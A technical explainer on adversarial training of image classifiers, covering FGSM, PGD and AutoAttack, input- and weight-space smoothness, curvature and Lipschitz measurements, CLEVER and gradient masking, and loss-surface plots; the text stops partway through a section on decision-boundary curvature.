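# Smoothness of the loss under adversarial training and its relation to robustness

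## What are adversarial training and the loss landscape, and what does smooth mean here?

Adversarial training aims to make a neural network resist small input changes designed to cause errors. Ordinary training fits the network to a set of labelled examples. Adversarial training first alters each example, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error, and then fits the network to the altered copy. Researchers developed the method mainly on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can change the predicted class.

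Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The loss landscape is the surface the loss forms as something is varied, such as the pixels of an image or the weights of the network. Adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother over images, but it can make the training objective less smooth over weights.

### Classifiers, logits and adversarial examples

An image classifier turns a vector $x$ of pixel values into one score per class. These scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ go by the name of logits, and the classifier answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

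$$\ell(x,y,\theta) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_{j} e^{z_j},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. A loss near zero means near certainty about the right class. With two classes, the answer is right exactly when the loss is below log 2, about 0.69. A ten-class network that gives every class the same logit has a loss of log 10, about 2.30.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and for every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got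 about half of them right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

A claim about robustness therefore needs a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget ε, and a norm for measuring it. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value up or down by up to eight levels.

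The two budgets permit different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by eight levels gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Changing a single value by 127 levels, half the full range, stays within the L2 budget but is about 16 times the L∞ budget.

### The min-max objective and the attacks that approximate it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

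$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\, \ell(x+\delta,\,y,\,\theta)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce the adversarial loss, which is the average of this worst-case loss over the data. If the worst-case loss at an image is close to zero, no permitted perturbation of that image fools the network. In practice, the trainer attacks each image in a batch and makes an ordinary weight update on the attacked copies.

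Finding the maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, so adversarial training usually uses an approximate attack instead.

The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as a straight line near $x$. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss in the pixels. On a straight line, a perturbation changes the loss by $\delta\cdot g = \sum_i \delta_i g_i$. When every $\delta_i$ must lie between −ε and ε, this sum is largest if each pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

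$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Suppose $g = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and ε = 0.1. The perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, and the predicted rise in loss is 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Software then clips the perturbed input to legal pixel values, as described in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). One FGSM step finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier, but for a deep network its accuracy depends on how well a straight line approximates the change in loss.

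Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each. Despite its name, it increases the loss. Under an L∞ budget, the loop runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss in the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
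4. Project back into the budget, which here means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD, using steps of two levels and a budget of eight levels. Each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack and the budget, and it is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that budget.

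To examine how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods reach similar losses, but, as the team acknowledged, it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that none of them reaches.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD as people ran it often fell short for more mundane reasons, including a badly chosen fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss itself. They proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls. One maximizes the cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of logit differences that doesn't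 change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, it fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The best single attack in AutoAttack lowered it to 44.28%, and combining the attacks lowered it slightly further because they succeed on different images. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

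### Two landscapes

The loss depends on the pixels $x$ and the weights $\theta$, so it has two landscapes. The input-space landscape is the loss as a function of the image, with the weights held fixed, and every image has its own surface around it. The weight-space landscape is the loss as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed. The whole dataset shares one such surface, and training moves the weights across it.

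A loss can be smooth in the input without being smooth in the weights, even in a network with one pixel $x$ and one weight $\theta$. If the correct label is +1 and the loss is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-\theta x})$, the second derivative is $\theta^2 s$ in $x$ and $x^2 s$ in $\theta$, where $s = p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the probability on the correct label. At $x = 10$ and $\theta = 0.1$, these are about 0.002 and 19.7, so the second derivative is ten thousand times larger in the weight than in the pixel.

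Most of the apparent contradictions in this literature come from confusing input space with weight space. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, reported that adversarial training greatly lowers the curvature of the loss. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, reported that it increases curvature. Both can be right, because the first group took second derivatives of the plain loss with respect to the pixels, while the second took second derivatives of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, where the inner maximum can also create kinks in the surface. When a paper in this field mentions "the Hessian", it helps to check which variable and which loss it refers to.

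### Five things that "smooth" can mean

Even within one space, authors use "smooth" for several properties. Four can describe any function, whether its inputs are pixels or weights. The fifth, flatness, describes a minimum in weight space.

A function is Lipschitz if its value never changes faster than some fixed rate:

$$|f(a)-f(b)| \le C\,\|a-b\| \quad\text{for all } a, b.$$

The smallest such $C$ is the Lipschitz constant. The function $f(x)=|x|$ and the ReLU, $\max(x,0)$, the standard nonlinear unit in image networks, both have constant 1, even though each has a corner at zero. For a linear layer, the constant depends on the norm. In L2 it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and in L∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights along a row. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes the simplest bound for a whole network,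 the product of its layers' constants. A loss with constant $C$ can rise by at most $C\varepsilon$ within the budget, so a small constant is appealing for robustness. A theoretical paper, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025), repeats the common expectation that networks with smaller constants resist attacks better.

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, put the same condition on the gradient instead of the value:

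$$\|\nabla f(a)-\nabla f(b)\| \le C\,\|a-b\|.$$

From here on, "smooth" means that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $C$. The function $x^2$ is smooth with $C=2$, because its gradient is $2x$, but it is not Lipschitz in value over the whole line, because it gets steeper without limit. The function $|x|$ is Lipschitz in value but not smooth, because its gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Liu and colleagues use "smooth" more loosely and require only that the gradient be continuous. Szegedy and colleagues used "smoothness assumption" to mean that images very close to a training image get the same label.

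Curvature is how fast the gradient changes at a point. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measure it along different directions. A steep straight line such as $f(x)=100x$ has zero curvature everywhere. Kanai and colleagues state that if the gradient has Lipschitz constant $C$ and the Hessian exists everywhere, no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds $C$ in absolute value. This is because the Hessian times a unit vector $v$ is the limit of $(\nabla f(x+hv)-\nabla f(x))/h$ as $h$ shrinks to zero, and the Lipschitz condition caps the length of that quotient at $C$. Small eigenvalues at *almost* every point do not guarantee a Lipschitz gradient, since $|x|$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at its corner, where the slope jumps. This problem arises in practice with ReLU networks, whose logits are piecewise linear in the pixels.

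Local linearity looks at a whole neighbourhood at once. Qin and colleagues measure it by the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the loss and its straight-line prediction:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\,\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)\,\big|.$$

A tiny ripple shows how this differs from curvature. At $x=0$ the function $0.0001\cos(1000x)$ has a second derivative of −100, and yet it never strays more than 0.0002 from its tangent. The parabola $50x^2$ bends just as hard at zero, and within a budget of 0.03 it strays by 0.045, over two hundred times as far. For robustness within a budget the gap is the more relevant number, because it enters directly into a bound that follows from the triangle inequality:

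$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \le |\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The rise in loss has a part due to slope and a part due to bend.

A flat minimum is a set of trained weights around which the loss rises little when the weights change. Consider a two-layer network that multiplies its single input by $\theta_1$ and then by $\theta_2$, with training loss $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$. Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum with zero loss and gives the same outputs. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) but about 200 at (10, 0.1). Flatness measured this way therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Liu and colleagues mention similar counterexamples for ReLU networks.

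A loss can be smooth and still be high. Adding 10 to a loss everywhere doesn't change its Lipschitz constant, smoothness, curvature or local linearity. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts "frog" has a constant loss around every image, so all four quantities are zero, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%. Its robust accuracy is also 10%, because no attack can change its prediction.

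Zero curvature also does not make a network robust if its loss is steep. Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 at some image, and the loss rises linearly by 100 per unit change in one pixel. The gradient is constant, so the curvature and $\gamma$ are both zero. The loss still crosses log 2, where the predicted class changes, after the pixel changes by 0.006, or about one and a half pixel levels.

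### The argument about linearity

Szegedy and colleagues had described networks as computing "fairly discontinuous" functions of their inputs. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. For a linear score $w\cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, weights of average size 0.01 are enough to shift the score by almost 1. Designers choose ReLUs and similar units because near-linear networks are easy to train, so on this account the same near-linearity makes networks both easy to train and fragile.

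Goodfellow's team had decent evidence that networks are close to linear. When they moved a digit image along the FGSM direction, the logits were conspicuously piecewise linear. On MNIST, one FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 gave a maxout network, a near-linear design of the time, an error rate of 89.4%. FGSM relies on a linear approximation, so it could not work this well if the function it approximates were too far from linear.

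Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues challenged this diagnosis in 2018. They found that the loss near the data was much more linear after adversarial training, and argued that this linearity was the source of the robustness. One of their tables offers evidence of the linearity without measuring curvature. With a budget of four pixel levels on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, so the straight-line attack missed many adversarial examples. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. PGD's extra steps now lowered accuracy by only 4.1 points, as expected if the loss hardly bends within the budget.

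Distinguishing slope from curvature resolves much of the disagreement. Goodfellow's $\varepsilon m n$ is a slope term, the same quantity that FGSM maximises, and everyone agrees that a steep slope is bad. The 2014 paper also describes a resistant function as one that is constant near each training point and takes different values at different points. Such a function is linear near each point, with slope zero, but it has to bend somewhere between classes, so Goodfellow and colleagues were right to ask for nonlinearity over long distances. Their account did not predict that robust networks would be closer to linear than other networks within the perturbation budget.

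## How is the smoothness of a trained network measured?

For a real network, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels is too large to compute in full for more than a few images. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. A typical ImageNet network takes 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Researchers therefore estimate smoothness from losses and gradients at selected points, and the estimate depends on which points they select.

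### Curvature from pairs of gradients

Curvature along one direction takes only two gradients. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image $x$, move a distance $h$ in a direction $z$, compute the gradient again, and divide the difference by $h$:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h}.$$

The result approximates the Hessian times $z$, without anyone having to write the Hessian down. Each new direction costs one more backward pass through the network. (Comparing only the directions of two such gradients, with a random shift between them, gives a related measure called gradient alignment.)

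For example, the function $\ell = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ has gradient $(2x_1+x_2,\ x_1+2x_2)$ and a Hessian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). At $x=(1,0)$ the gradient is (2, 1). With $z=(1,0)$ and $h=0.5$, the gradient at $x+hz=(1.5,0)$ is (3, 1.5). The difference between the two gradients is (1, 0.5), and dividing it by $h$ gives (2, 1), the first column of the Hessian. Because $\ell$ is quadratic, any nonzero $h$ gives the same result.

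Power iteration uses these products to find the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. It starts from a random vector $z$, replaces it with $Hz$, rescales it to length one, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value comes to dominate. In the example, the direction moves from (1, 0) to (2, 1), (5, 4) and (14, 13), approaching (1, 1). Successive multiplications stretch the vector by factors of 2.24, 2.86, 2.98 and 3.00, approaching the true eigenvalue of 3. Convergence is quick here because the other eigenvalue is only 1, but it is much slower when the two largest eigenvalues are close in absolute value.

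The Frobenius norm summarises all the eigenvalues instead of just the largest. Its square is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, here $3^2+1^2=10$. We can estimate this square by averaging $\|Hz\|^2$ over many random vectors $z$ with independent standard normal entries. In the example, $\|Hz\|^2 = 5z_1^2+8z_1z_2+5z_2^2$. On average $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$ equal 1 and $z_1z_2$ equals 0, so the expected value is 10. Single draws are noisy, since $z=(1,1)$ gives 18 and $z=(1,-1)$ gives 2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 random vectors per image.

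A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros has the same Frobenius norm as one with all 3,072 eigenvalues equal to 1. The two are quite different for robustness, because an attacker can choose the direction of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team therefore also computed all 3,072 eigenvalues at 100 random test images, and found that only a few were large. Building the full Hessian takes 3,072 Hessian-vector products per image, so this method is practical only for small images and small samples.

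The same procedures work in weight space, where $z$ is a change to the weights. Liu and colleagues used the top eigenvalues to estimate how fast the gradient of the adversarial loss changes near the current weights. This takes far more computation, because each gradient covers many images and requires an attack on each one. If an evaluator changes the weights but reuses the old adversarial examples, the measurement leaves out any change in the worst-case perturbation.

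### Why the step size matters

For ReLU networks, a finite step $h$ is a better choice than the exact $Hz$ (the limit $h \to 0$), which software can also compute. The logits of these networks are piecewise linear, so the pointwise Hessian of the logits is zero almost everywhere, whether or not the network is robust.

Even where the logits are locally linear, the loss has some pointwise curvature because the softmax is nonlinear. Its Hessian there is $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, where $J$ contains the gradients of the logits and $p$ the class probabilities. The middle matrix shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. With two classes at probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, its largest eigenvalue is about 0.002. The exact Hessian can therefore be tiny simply because the network is confident, even if the gradient changes completely a short distance away.

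Suppose the slope of a one-pixel loss is 0 up to $x=0.01$ and 5 beyond it. Measured from $x=0$, the curvature estimate is 0 with a step of $h=0.001$, 167 with $h=0.03$, and 5 with $h=1$. None of these is the true curvature. For an attack budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the estimate with $h=0.03$ is the useful one because an attacker can reach the jump in slope at $x=0.01$.

The units of $h$ also matter. In their experiments on training for low curvature, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used $h=1.5$ along a direction with unit L2 norm, spread evenly over the pixels, which moves each of the 3,072 values by 0.027. If pixels run from 0 to 1, this is about seven intensity levels, close to the usual L∞ budget. If they run from 0 to 255, the range the paper gives for its datasets, it is about a fortieth of one level. A curvature figure is therefore hard to interpret without the step size and pixel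 scale.

### Searching the whole budget for a bend

Measuring the local linearity error γ does not require choosing $h$. The loss and gradient are computed once at the image, and PGD then maximizes the gap between the loss and its linear approximation, instead of the loss itself. Qin and colleagues ran 50 steps per measurement, which takes about as much computation as a strong attack.

The error of the straight-line prediction has the same units as the loss, so the two can be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, Qin's team measured errors of around 10 for networks trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. An error of 10 is more than four times the loss of a uniform guess, which makes the prediction useless.

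The measured value is only a lower limit on the true γ, because PGD may not find the largest gap. If the loss surface is irregular enough to make PGD fail as an attack, PGD could also fail to find this gap. The bound on the rise in loss requires the true γ, so using the measured value gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Estimating the steepest slope, and CLEVER

Slope leads more directly to a safe distance. Let the margin $g(x)$ be the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class. The network switches to the other class only if the margin falls to zero. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least $g(x)/L$. With a margin of 2 and $L=10$, no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can succeed. The bound $L$ only has to hold within a ball around the image, provided the safe distance is capped at the ball's radius.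 Within that ball, $L$ is the largest norm of the margin's gradient, using the L2 norm for L2 perturbations and the sum of the absolute gradient entries for L∞ perturbations.

The obvious way to estimate $L$ is to sample random points in the ball and take the largest gradient norm. The sampled maximum can't exceed the true one, so the estimate tends to be too low. This makes the calculated safe distance too long, so adversarial examples may exist within it.

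Measuring slopes between pairs of random points usually gives only a small fraction of the steepest slope, because in 3,072 dimensions the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) tested this method on a small CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes. The estimated safe L2 distance averaged 2.50, but an attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.37.

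Their alternative, CLEVER, extrapolates from the sampled maxima to the unseen true maximum:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest norm.
3. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as $L$.
5. Report $g(x)/L$, or the radius of the ball if that is smaller.

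The fourth step relies on a theorem about the maximum of a large sample. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Of the three, the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end, which suits a bounded gradient norm. Computing the score for one image and one target class takes 512,000 gradients.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score was 0.15, which is below the attack's 0.37, as a lower bound should be. The score was less reliable on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. For 15% to 25% of images, depending on how the team chose the target class, it exceeded the L2 distance at which an attack had already succeeded. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images. A true lower bound would never exceed that distance, though Weng's team noted that the violations were fairly small.

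*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that CLEVER can fail completely. In its example, an ordinary, fragile network is preceded by a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is now zero at nearly every point. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients, and its score indicates great robustness. A staircase has jumps, so it is not Lipschitz and falls outside CLEVER's assumptions. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with very steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz, but random samples almost never land on a ramp. He added that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect, and that CLEVER's output does not show when it does.

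Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that CLEVER is for evaluators with full access to the network, who can see the staircase function and compute gradients as if it were absent. They tested this on an ImageNet network by reducing the colour depth of its inputs to three bits, and separately by compressing them as JPEGs. With random target classes, the average score fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with reduced colour depth and 0.28 with JPEG compression, so neither step inflated the score. They also argued that CLEVER avoids softmax saturation by using logits, and that its samples are spread widely enough that they are likely to escape a small masked region around the image.

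The reply works when someone can identify and remove the mask, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It is much weaker when the masking arises in the trained weights themselves, because there is no separate layer to remove and the evaluator may not suspect masking. This second case is more worrying for adversarial training, since training on weak attacks can produce it by accident. A high CLEVER score is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless strong attacks also fail.

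### Loss-surface plots

Many papers on adversarial training include a three-dimensional plot of the loss. In input space, the plot shows $\ell(x+au+bv)$ as height over a grid of values for $a$ and $b$, where $x$ is an image and $u$ and $v$ are two directions. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) uses the gradient as one direction and a random vector as the other, on a 50 × 50 grid, which requires 2,500 forward passes per image.

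In weight space the two directions are usually random, and a step of fixed size can change the loss by different amounts in networks that compute the same function. In the earlier two-layer network with loss $(\theta_1\theta_2-1)^2$, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to 0.044 in the first case and 1.04 in the second, so a plot would make the second network look much sharper. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) proposed filter normalisation to fix this. A filter is a group of weights that produces one output channel, and the method rescales each filter of the random direction to the norm of the matching filter in the network. In the example, a step of 10% of each weight gives (1.1, 1.1) and (11, 0.11), which both have a loss of 0.044.

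*Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) points out that, even with filter normalisation, a loss plot depends on which random directions the researcher samples. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that values in some networks' plots still explode, because filter normalisation limits the change in the weights but not the change in the layers' outputs. Numerical measures of flatness, such as the average or worst rise in loss over weight changes of a given size, are therefore often preferable.

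The bigger problem is that a plot along two directions shows very little of the surface. The average curvature along a random direction equals the average eigenvalue. If one of 3,072 eigenvalues is 1,000 and the rest are zero, the expected curvature along a random direction is 0.33, and the plot will almost certainly look flat. Using the gradient as one direction helps more for some networks than for others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature was 0.43 in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. The contribution of the highest-curvature direction scales with the square of this cosine, so a slice along the gradient would capture roughly a fifth of the largest curvature in the first network and four fifths in the second.

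One jagged slice proves that the loss surface is not smooth there, but a smooth slice does not rule out jaggedness in other directions or around other images. Qin and colleagues published a jagged slice around a photograph of a deer, for a network trained with one-step PGD.

In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small guide network alongside the main one. They plotted the loss along a random direction and a direction found by twenty-step PGD, and took the "visibly flatter" surface to indicate improved robustness. Robustness did improve somewhat, with accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rising from 52.23% for the baseline to 53.87% for the better version of their method. But the evidence for that gain of 1.64 points comes from the attack, and the plot could not have shown it. Because the plot uses a PGD direction, it can also miss weaknesses that PGD misses. In the same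 paper's comparison, another training method, GAIRAT, kept 59.54% accuracy under twenty-step PGD but only 40.30% under AutoAttack.

You and Lee acknowledged that a plot around one image gives a limited view, so they also measured the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images. This average was generally smaller with their new training loss, which is designed to flatten the landscape. However, adding that loss to FGSM-RS, a fast training method, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.34% to 38.48%. They suggested that FGSM-RS generates poor adversarial examples, so the new loss smooths the surface in the wrong places.

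| Tool | Space | What it reports | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-difference $Hz$ | Input or weights | Change in the gradient along one direction | Depends on the step $h$; a tiny step misses the kinks of ReLU networks |
| Power iteration | Input or weights | Eigenvalue largest in absolute value | Ignores all other eigenvalues; slow when the top two are close |
| Frobenius estimate | Input or weights | Root of the sum of squared eigenvalues | Cannot separate one large eigenvalue from many small ones; noisy with few draws |
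| Local linearity error γ | Input | Largest gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction within the budget | The search can miss the largest gap; a steep straight slope scores zero |
| Sampled slopes or gradient norms | Input | Estimate of the local Lipschitz constant | Usually too low, which makes the network look too robust |
| CLEVER | Input | Estimated minimum distance to an adversarial example | Not a true bound; gradient masking can inflate it without warning |
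| Loss-surface plot | Input or weights | Loss on a two-dimensional slice | Misses nearly all directions; in weight space, also depends on scaling |

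## Does adversarial training make the loss smoother around the inputs?

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier's loss smoother around its inputs, provided the attack used in training is strong enough. The training minimises the highest loss near each image. If the loss is low at the image, it can only be high nearby if it rises steeply or curves upwards, so lowering the nearby maximum tends to reduce both slope and curvature.

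### What the adversarial loss penalises

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss in the pixels at an image $x$, and $H$ its Hessian. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta\cdot g + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

Under an L∞ budget, the linear term is largest at the FGSM perturbation $\delta = \varepsilon s$, where $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Its value there is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Putting the same perturbation into the quadratic term gives

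$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,s^\top Hs.$$

Minimising this sum lowers the ordinary loss, the slope, and any upward curvature along the attack direction $s$. It does not discourage downward curvature along $s$, because that makes the last term negative. For an L2 budget, the slope term becomes $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$ and the curvature is taken along the gradient.

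The curvature term can be large despite the factor $\varepsilon^2$, because $s$ is a long vector. For a CIFAR-10 image its L2 length is about 55.4, so $s^\top Hs$ is 3,072 times the curvature along the unit vector in the same direction. At ε = 8/255, the whole term is about 1.5 times that curvature. A curvature of 1 would therefore add about 1.5 to the loss, which is more than twice log 2, the loss at which a two-class network changes its answer.

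The formula can fail in two ways. First, the FGSM perturbation may not maximise the quadratic. It is guaranteed to do so if no pixel's derivative can change sign within the budget, which holds when $\varepsilon\sum_j|H_{ij}| < |g_i|$ for every pixel $i$. If each pixel in the earlier example, with $g=(2,-1,0.5)$ and ε = 0.1, has a second derivative of −10 and the pixels do not interact, the formula gives a rise of 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20. The true maximum is 0.2125, because the best change to the third pixel is 0.05 instead of the full 0.1.

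That error is small, but the Taylor expansion can also fail badly when the network is confident. With two classes the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin of the correct logit over the other. Suppose $m=7$ at the image and an attack can lower it linearly to −3. The loss then rises from 0.001 to 3.05. The first and second derivatives at the image predict a rise of only about 0.05, because the loss as a function of $m$ is nearly flat at $m=7$, however fast the margin falls. Kinks in ReLU networks cause similar errors, since the Hessian at the image doesn't capture them. The expansion is therefore most accurate for networks that are already fairly smooth.

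A cruder argument doesn't need a Taylor expansion. Cross-entropy is never negative, so if the highest loss within the budget is 0.2, the losses at any two permitted points differ by at most 0.2. Lowering the adversarial loss therefore limits how much the loss can vary within the budget, although small, rapid fluctuations can remain.

This argument only covers images where training has succeeded, which are mostly training images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept about 93% accuracy under PGD attack on training images but only 43.5% on test images. Smoothness around new images therefore has to be measured.

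Both arguments also depend on the training attack coming close to the maximum loss within the perturbation budget. A one-step attack tests the loss at a single point, so the loss can be low there and high elsewhere within the budget. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues found that local linearity errors were about a hundred times larger after training with one or two PGD steps than with four or more.

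### Curvature profiles and decision boundaries

The best-known measurements come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They started with standard convolutional networks (ResNet-18) trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They then fine-tuned the networks on adversarial examples, for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. Comparing each network before and after fine-tuning helped to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

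For each network, the team sorted the input Hessian's eigenvalues by size and averaged them over 100 test images to get what they called a curvature profile. On both datasets, the curvature was concentrated in a few large eigenvalues, which fine-tuning strongly reduced.

This concentration helps explain how training against one attack direction can lower the whole curvature profile. A few directions carry most of the curvature, and the gradient lies partly along them, as the cosine of 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network showed. Flattening the loss along the gradient should therefore remove much of the total curvature.

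Moosavi-Dezfooli's team also plotted decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes. Each plot showed a plane through a test image, with one axis perpendicular to the boundary and the other in a random direction. After fine-tuning, the boundaries were further from the image and visibly flatter. These plots are weaker evidence than the eigenvalues because each shows only a single random slice.

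There is an obvious objection to the eigenvalues, which is that a network's loss can become smoother simply because its logits shrink. Dividing every logit by ten divides the logits' gradients and Hessians by ten as well, but it changes no prediction and so adds no robustness. The curvature of the decision boundary avoids this problem. Let $F$ be the correct class's logit minus another's, so that the boundary between the two classes is the surface $F=0$. Up to sign, its curvature along a unit vector $v$ lying in the boundary is

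$$\frac{v^\top(\nabla^2F)\,v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

Rescaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom equally, and the curvature stays the same.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this quantity on CIFAR-10 for two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 0.5. The formula uses second derivatives, so they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth alternative, which had little effect on accuracy. For each of 50 test images, they found ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close.

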